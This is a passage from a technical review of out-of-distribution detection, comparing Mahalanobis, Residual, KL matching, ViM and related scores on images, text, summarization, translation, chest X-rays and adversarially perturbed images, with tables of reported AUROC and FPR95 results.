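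If the covariance comes from $N$ images, random matrix theory predicts that the average increase grows to $s/(1-d/N)$. But the standard deviation of ordinary scores grows faster, to $\sqrt{2d/(1-d/N)^3}$. The deviation now stands out by

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{N}}$$

The detector keeps 71% of its sensitivity with twice as many images as features, and 95% with ten times as many. For BiT's 2,048 features, ten times as many is about 20,000 images, far fewer than the 1.2 million in ImageNet. The true requirement is probably somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out errors in the class means and real features have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

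A fraction of the training set was also enough in experiments on ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed their statistics from 100 images per class, or 100,000 in total. When they drew different images for three of the networks, their main measure typically changed very little for every score except kernel PCA.

This is possible because the classes share one covariance. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) reports that reducing the number of features first can improve detection, because there is then enough data to fit more flexible distributions.

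The Mahalanobis score works poorly with very little data. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tests a text classifier trained on only five examples per class. Its features and its covariance estimate may both be poor. To separate the two problems, the experiment keeps the network fixed and computes the covariance from samples of different sizes, drawn from a full set of about 30,000 examples. With 60 examples, detection was poor, partly because a covariance matrix computed from so few examples has no inverse.

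Shrinkage is the usual remedy. In the version that paper describes, the covariance becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance of a feature and $I$ is the identity matrix. All directions in which the sample has no variance get the same small variance, and therefore the same weight. Outside the directions that the sample covers, the score then works like Residual, which also weights its remaining directions equally.

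The user still has to choose $\alpha$. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses a formula by Ledoit and Wolf that estimates the best value from the sample, without needing OOD examples. How much this helps seems to vary. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applies the same kind of correction to a Mahalanobis detector on pretrained image features and finds that it has little effect on overall performance.

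### When the training data are unavailable

The need for training data is a harder limit than storage or computation, because the owner may keep the data confidential and a better program can't replace it. Liu and colleagues designed GEN for commercial networks whose owners often reveal only the output. If a service returns only class probabilities, a user can't compute the Mahalanobis distance, pNML or Residual, even with the original training images. KL matching would still work, but in Liu and colleagues' comparison it was no better than GEN, which needs no training data.

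Even the output may have been altered. Owners sometimes divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, to make the probabilities match the observed accuracy. On Swin, MSP had an average AUROC of 87.6% with the original logits, 88.5% with a temperature of 2 and 78.0% with a temperature of 0.2. Liu and colleagues found that GEN's AUROC was less sensitive to the temperature. Temperature does not change how the maximum logit ranks inputs, but a service that returns only probabilities does not provide that logit.

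A user who has the network's weights but not its training data can still approximate the statistics from any sufficiently large collection of ID images. Only the Mahalanobis distance needs these images to be labelled. KL matching originally used held-out images. For the other detectors, the collection has to be representative. If it lacks some kinds of ID image, the detector may flag them as unfamiliar even though the network learned them well.

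The owner could also publish the statistics with the weights. For the network in the table, this would add at most 25 megabytes and would not require releasing any images. But the statistics fit only the exact network that produced them. Fine-tuning changes the network's features, so anyone who fine-tunes it needs suitable ID images to recompute the statistics.

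## Use on text, medical images and inputs altered by an attacker

Most of the results so far come from classifiers of ordinary photographs. The formulas need only feature vectors or class probabilities, so they can be applied just as easily to text and medical scans, but the evidence there is less complete. Researchers have tested the Mahalanobis distance in all of these settings and KL matching and Residual in some of them. None of the main studies includes pNML.

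### Text classifiers

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer outputs one vector per token. But a detector needs a single vector for the whole text. In a text classifier, this is the input to the last layer. A model that generates text has no such vector, so detectors usually average the vectors of all the tokens.

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested classifiers that sort requests to a digital assistant by intent, meaning what the user wants. In the CLINC150 data set, which has 150 intents, the OOD requests ask for things the assistant can't do. In ROSTD they are mostly vague or emotional remarks, and in SNIPS they belong to intents left out of training. RoBERTa is a transformer pretrained on English text, and the CNN is a much simpler convolutional network.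 Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Data set | RoBERTa: MSP | RoBERTa: Mahalanobis | CNN: MSP | CNN: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1% / 12.5% | 98.4% / 7.3% | 94.1% / 24.4% | 95.2% / 27.8% |
| ROSTD | 99.3% / 1.8% | 99.8% / 1.0% | 95.2% / 32.5% | 98.1% / 7.8% |
| SNIPS | 95.3% / 18.2% | 97.6% / 11.2% | 93.7% / 20.2% | 87.1% / 37.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on all three data sets with RoBERTa, but with the CNN it has a worse FPR95 on two of them. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the feature space. After fine-tuning on the intents, RoBERTa's class means are almost perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and most requests lie close to their class mean. Ordinary requests therefore occupy only about as many directions as there are intents. On CLINC150, the OOD requests stood out in the directions after the first 150, the same low-variance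 effect that Kamoi and Kobayashi found in images. This effect did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning, or in the CNN. The marginal distance, which ignores the intent labels, worked about as well as the original and worsened less when there was less training data.

Most of the remaining errors are requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepts requests to read one out. Other errors come from the labels. One request for a weather forecast is labelled OOD, although weather is one of the 150 intents.

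KL matching does badly on text. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) compared eight detectors on RoBERTa, including KL matching and ViM but not the Mahalanobis distance. On a classifier trained on news headlines from seven topics, with headlines from ten other topics as OOD data, AUROC was 62.9% for KL matching, 74.2% for MSP, 77.6% for the energy score and 79.9% for ViM. KL matching also scored below MSP in every other test. When the classifier was trained to label film reviews as positive or negative and the OOD data were Yelp reviews of businesses, KL matching reached only 32.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

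The small number of classes may explain that result. Suppose the template for positive reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.97. A review that the classifier gives 0.999 then scores 0.026, while one that it gives 0.95 scores 0.006. If the classifier is nearly certain about most film reviews and slightly less certain about the Yelp reviews, KL matching ranks the Yelp reviews as more familiar than the film reviews.

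ViM was the best method when Baran and colleagues trained on online discussions of one subject (computers, politics or sport) and tested on the others, with AUROCs from 97.3% to 98.6%. It was less reliable when the texts differed greatly in length. With the headline classifier, whose training texts average ten words, ViM had an AUROC of 90.6% on long film reviews, compared with 96.6% for MSP. No detector did well on nonsense headlines made by shuffling the words within each known topic. ViM's AUROC on these was 60.7%, so it evidently responds more to which words appear than to whether the text makes sense.

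### Summaries and translations

A model that writes summaries or translations has no class labels to group its training texts by. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore fitted one Gaussian to the averaged final-layer token vectors of all the task's training texts, and a background Gaussian to general web text. Their relative score is the distance to the first Gaussian minus the distance to the second, so a text counts as OOD if it is closer to general web text than to the training texts.

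They computed these scores for both the input and the output of PEGASUS, a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The table gives AUROC and uses perplexity as the counterpart of MSP. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own output.

| OOD texts | Perplexity | Distance, input | Relative distance, input | Distance, output | Relative distance, output |
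|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 66.5% | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

The plain distance works better than perplexity on every set, and the background Gaussian helps most with news from other publishers, which is the hardest case. For that news, the output is a better signal than the input, perhaps because bad summaries look very different from good ones. For example, when given a CNN article, the model often wrote only "All images are copyrighted".

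For English–French translation, scoring the input worked better than scoring the output. The relative distance raised AUROC from 73.7% to 95.7% on passages from the Koran and from 70.4% to 84.0% on medical texts, but lowered it from 51.1% to 38.9% on legal texts. Of all the test sets, the legal texts shared the most individual words with the training data, and the model translated them well, so accepting them probably did little harm, although it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

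Knowing whether an output is good is often more useful than knowing whether the input is OOD. Perplexity predicts output quality much better on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. Its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.256 on BBC articles and 0.068 on chat dialogues. Across all the rated summaries, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the relative distance of the output and 0.415 for the sum of the two rankings. The training statistics and the model's output each add useful information, as with GEN and Residual on images.

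Averaging the token vectors also loses information. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens. If ordinary texts have token vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and OOD texts have them near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both kinds have averages near (0, 0). The paper's method replaces the plain average with several learned weighted averages, each emphasising different tokens, and then measures distances much as before. With the same PEGASUS model and no OOD data for training, this raised the average AUROC on inputs from 88.4% for the Mahalanobis distance to 98.9%, and cut FPR95 from 39.7% to 4.7%. Most of the gain came from the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where FPR95 fell from 92.2% to 12.9%. The improvement was smaller on translation, where FPR95 was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method.

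### Language models without their training data

Current general-purpose language models learn from enormous collections of text that users mostly can't obtain. Even if they could, a Gaussian fitted to nearly every kind of writing would be of little use for detection. In practice, users have to choose a smaller set of texts to define what counts as in-distribution.

The statistics can come from the data used to fine-tune the model for its task, as in the summarization experiments. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) similarly uses the training set of a guardrail, a model that screens requests to another language model. It averages token vectors from the second-to-last layer and computes one mean for safe requests, one for unsafe requests and a shared covariance. A request far from both means is treated as a new kind, even if the guardrail confidently calls it safe. If the available texts have no labels,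 Mahalanobis distances can still be inputs to a separately trained detector, an approach that *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) found effective.

The reference data can also be a small sample of the texts a system normally receives. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested this with Qwen3-0.6B and four other small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The reference sets had only 200 to 250 ordinary texts, too few to estimate the covariance of a full feature vector well, so Saghir used nine numbers, most of which describe how the model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer. A text counts as "OOD" here if it differs from the reference texts, though the model may well have seen many texts like it in pretraining.

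The Mahalanobis distance worked on some tasks and failed on others. With ordinary messages as the reference, it detected spam in a held-out test with an AUROC of 74.2%. With non-hateful tweets as the reference, it tended to rank hateful tweets as more ordinary than non-hateful ones, with an AUROC of 44.4%. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same nine numbers, so they contained useful information. The distance made the same error with ironic tweets and toxic comments.

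The average position of the hateful tweets was further from the reference, but the tweets were also more alike. A group's average squared distance is the squared distance of its centre plus a term for the spread around that centre. With nine features, ordinary texts average about 9, all from spread. A group with half the variance in every direction and a centre at a squared distance of 2 averages only 6.5, so most of its members may look more ordinary than the reference texts. When Saghir adjusted the hateful tweets to have the same total spread as the others, AUROC rose to 54.5%. This correction requires labels, so a detector can't use it in practice.

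Text length can also make detectors look better than they are. On spam, another score, based on changes between layers, fell from 91.9% to 53.0% once the spam and ordinary messages had similar lengths. The Mahalanobis distance went from 82.8% to 84.8% under the same change. Rankings are not always reversed. In ten earlier evaluations, five results were clearly above guessing and five were inconclusive. But a user with only ordinary texts cannot tell in advance whether the ranking will be reversed.

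### Chest X-rays and the choice of layer

In medical imaging, a detector often has to detect changes that don't affect the correct label, such as a new scanner or an implant. Medical benchmarks commonly count such images as OOD, or at least as a shift worth detecting, while the definition used for ImageNet is stricter.

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) examined which layer is best for measuring the distance. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, then added grey squares or white rings to held-out images. They measured the distance after every operation in the network. The squares and rings were easiest to detect at different depths, and the last hidden layer was poor at detecting the squares.

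They then tested real differences between scans. In the first test, they labelled half of the frontal scans in the CheXpert collection by hand to find pacemakers, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using only scans without medical devices, and used scans with pacemakers as OOD images. In the second test, they trained on scans of men and used scans of women as OOD images. The table gives AUROC averaged over five splits of the data.

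| Detector | Pacemakers: ResNet-18 | Pacemakers: VGG16 | Unseen sex: ResNet-18 | Unseen sex: VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.4% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Sum over all layers | 64.5% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Best single layer | 75.1% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |

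Mahalanobis distance is usually measured at the last hidden layer, where it does slightly worse than MSP, and leaving that layer out improves the sum over layers. The best single layer does much better, but finding it requires OOD images with the kind of abnormality to be detected. On ResNet-18, pacemakers were easiest to detect after operation 51 and unseen sex after operation 44. Anthony and Kamnitsas showed with the squares and rings that weights tuned for one kind of abnormality can make detection of another worse.

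They therefore suggest using several detectors at different depths and flagging an image if any of them does. With four such detectors on ResNet-18, the detection rates for ID and OOD images averaged 71.4% over the two tasks, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum. This is an upper bound, because they chose the thresholds using both kinds of OOD image. Adding detectors also increases false alarms. If four detectors each accept 95% of ordinary scans and make independent errors, together they accept only 81%, so each one needs a looser threshold.

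### Other clinical images

*OpenMIBOOD* covers three tasks: finding dividing cells in microscope images of tumours (MIDOG), recognising instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) and detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans (OASIS-3). The near-OOD inputs include images of other tumour types, other operations and brains with strokes or tumours. These are the near-OOD AUROCs.

| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
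|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| GEN | 55.5% | 51.6% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| KL matching | 51.5% | 56.3% | 44.5% | 50.8% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| Residual | 65.8% | 77.0% | 96.7% | 79.8% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Feature statistics help far more here than on ImageNet, and one likely reason is the small number of classes. The brain-scan classifier has only two, so its softmax output amounts to a single number, and GEN and MSP rank every image identically. A network with so few classes can classify images using only a few of the directions in its feature space.

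The surgical classifier's output probabilities can be misleading. They averaged 79% when it labelled an ordinary image as a "grasper", but 94% on OOD images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. These images lay near the grasper class in feature space, and the output-based scores averaged an AUROC of 33.7% on them.

The multi-layer version achieved excellent results, but it learned its weights from OOD validation images taken from the same collections as the near-OOD test images. It also relies heavily on differences in equipment and staining. It separated one set of tumour images almost perfectly when the tumour type, species, scanner and hospital all differed from the training data, but did much worse on a set where only the tumour type differed. A hospital could use it to detect a new scanner, but it is less reliable for detecting an unfamiliar disease. *Out-of-distribution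 Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, similarly reports that Mahalanobis methods tend to do well when the context of an image changes and poorly when its meaning changes.

The single-layer scores also do surprisingly badly on some far-OOD images. On the surgical task, the Mahalanobis distance, Residual and ViM scored only 51% to 57% on images from bowel examinations and eye operations, well below their near-OOD results. Combining scores can also worsen detection. On surgical images with moderate smoke, the energy score's AUROC of 23.7% pulled ViM well below Residual. Di Salvo and colleagues saw a more extreme case of this in their medical tests.

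### Images altered to fool the classifier

Lee and colleagues also tested their system for OOD images, including all layers and the perturbation step, on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. They used four attacks. FGSM changes every pixel once by a fixed amount, BIM repeats this in smaller steps, and DeepFool and CW search for very small changes that still alter the prediction.

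The detector's final step is a logistic regression, which needs examples of altered images. Lee and colleagues trained it on 10% of the test images and used the rest for evaluation. In the table, the first AUROC in each cell is for a detector trained on the attack it is tested on, and the second is for one trained only on FGSM. All results are for a ResNet.

| Classifier's data | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
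|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% / 98.9% | 91.6% / 78.1% | 95.8% / 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9% / 96.4% | 85.3% / 82.0% | 91.8% / 91.0% |
| SVHN | 97.2% / 95.4% | 95.7% / 72.2% | 92.2% / 86.7% |

FGSM was easy to detect, with an AUROC above 99% on all three data sets. A detector trained only on FGSM also worked well on BIM, a closely related attack, and fairly well on CW. DeepFool was much harder to detect without training examples of it, particularly on SVHN. With a DenseNet, however, leaving out those examples lowered the AUROC on SVHN only from 95.1% to 93.5%, so the loss depends on the network as well as the attack. The detector still mostly beat local intrinsic dimensionality, a leading method at the time, whose AUROC on DeepFool fell from 92.4% to 67.3% in the same SVHN test with the ResNet.

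These attacks targeted the classifier and took no account of the detector. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that small changes to an image can also cause errors in detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance, its relative version or MSP. Neither study tested KL matching, pNML or Residual.

We have no reason to expect those three to be safe, because all four detectors score an image using only its features or the network's output. In the worked example, any image with the features (2, 0, 0) gets exactly the same scores as T, whatever it shows. Very different images can also end up with similar feature vectors in a real network. BiT, for example, reduces the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to 2,048 features.

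Training statistics describe where the features of ordinary images usually lie, but they don't rule out other images with the same features. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images doesn't limit which other images it accepts. AUROC and FPR95 measure average performance on a fixed collection, but an attacker can search for images that the detector misclassifies. A guarantee would have to cover every change the attacker could make, which an average over ordinary data can't do.
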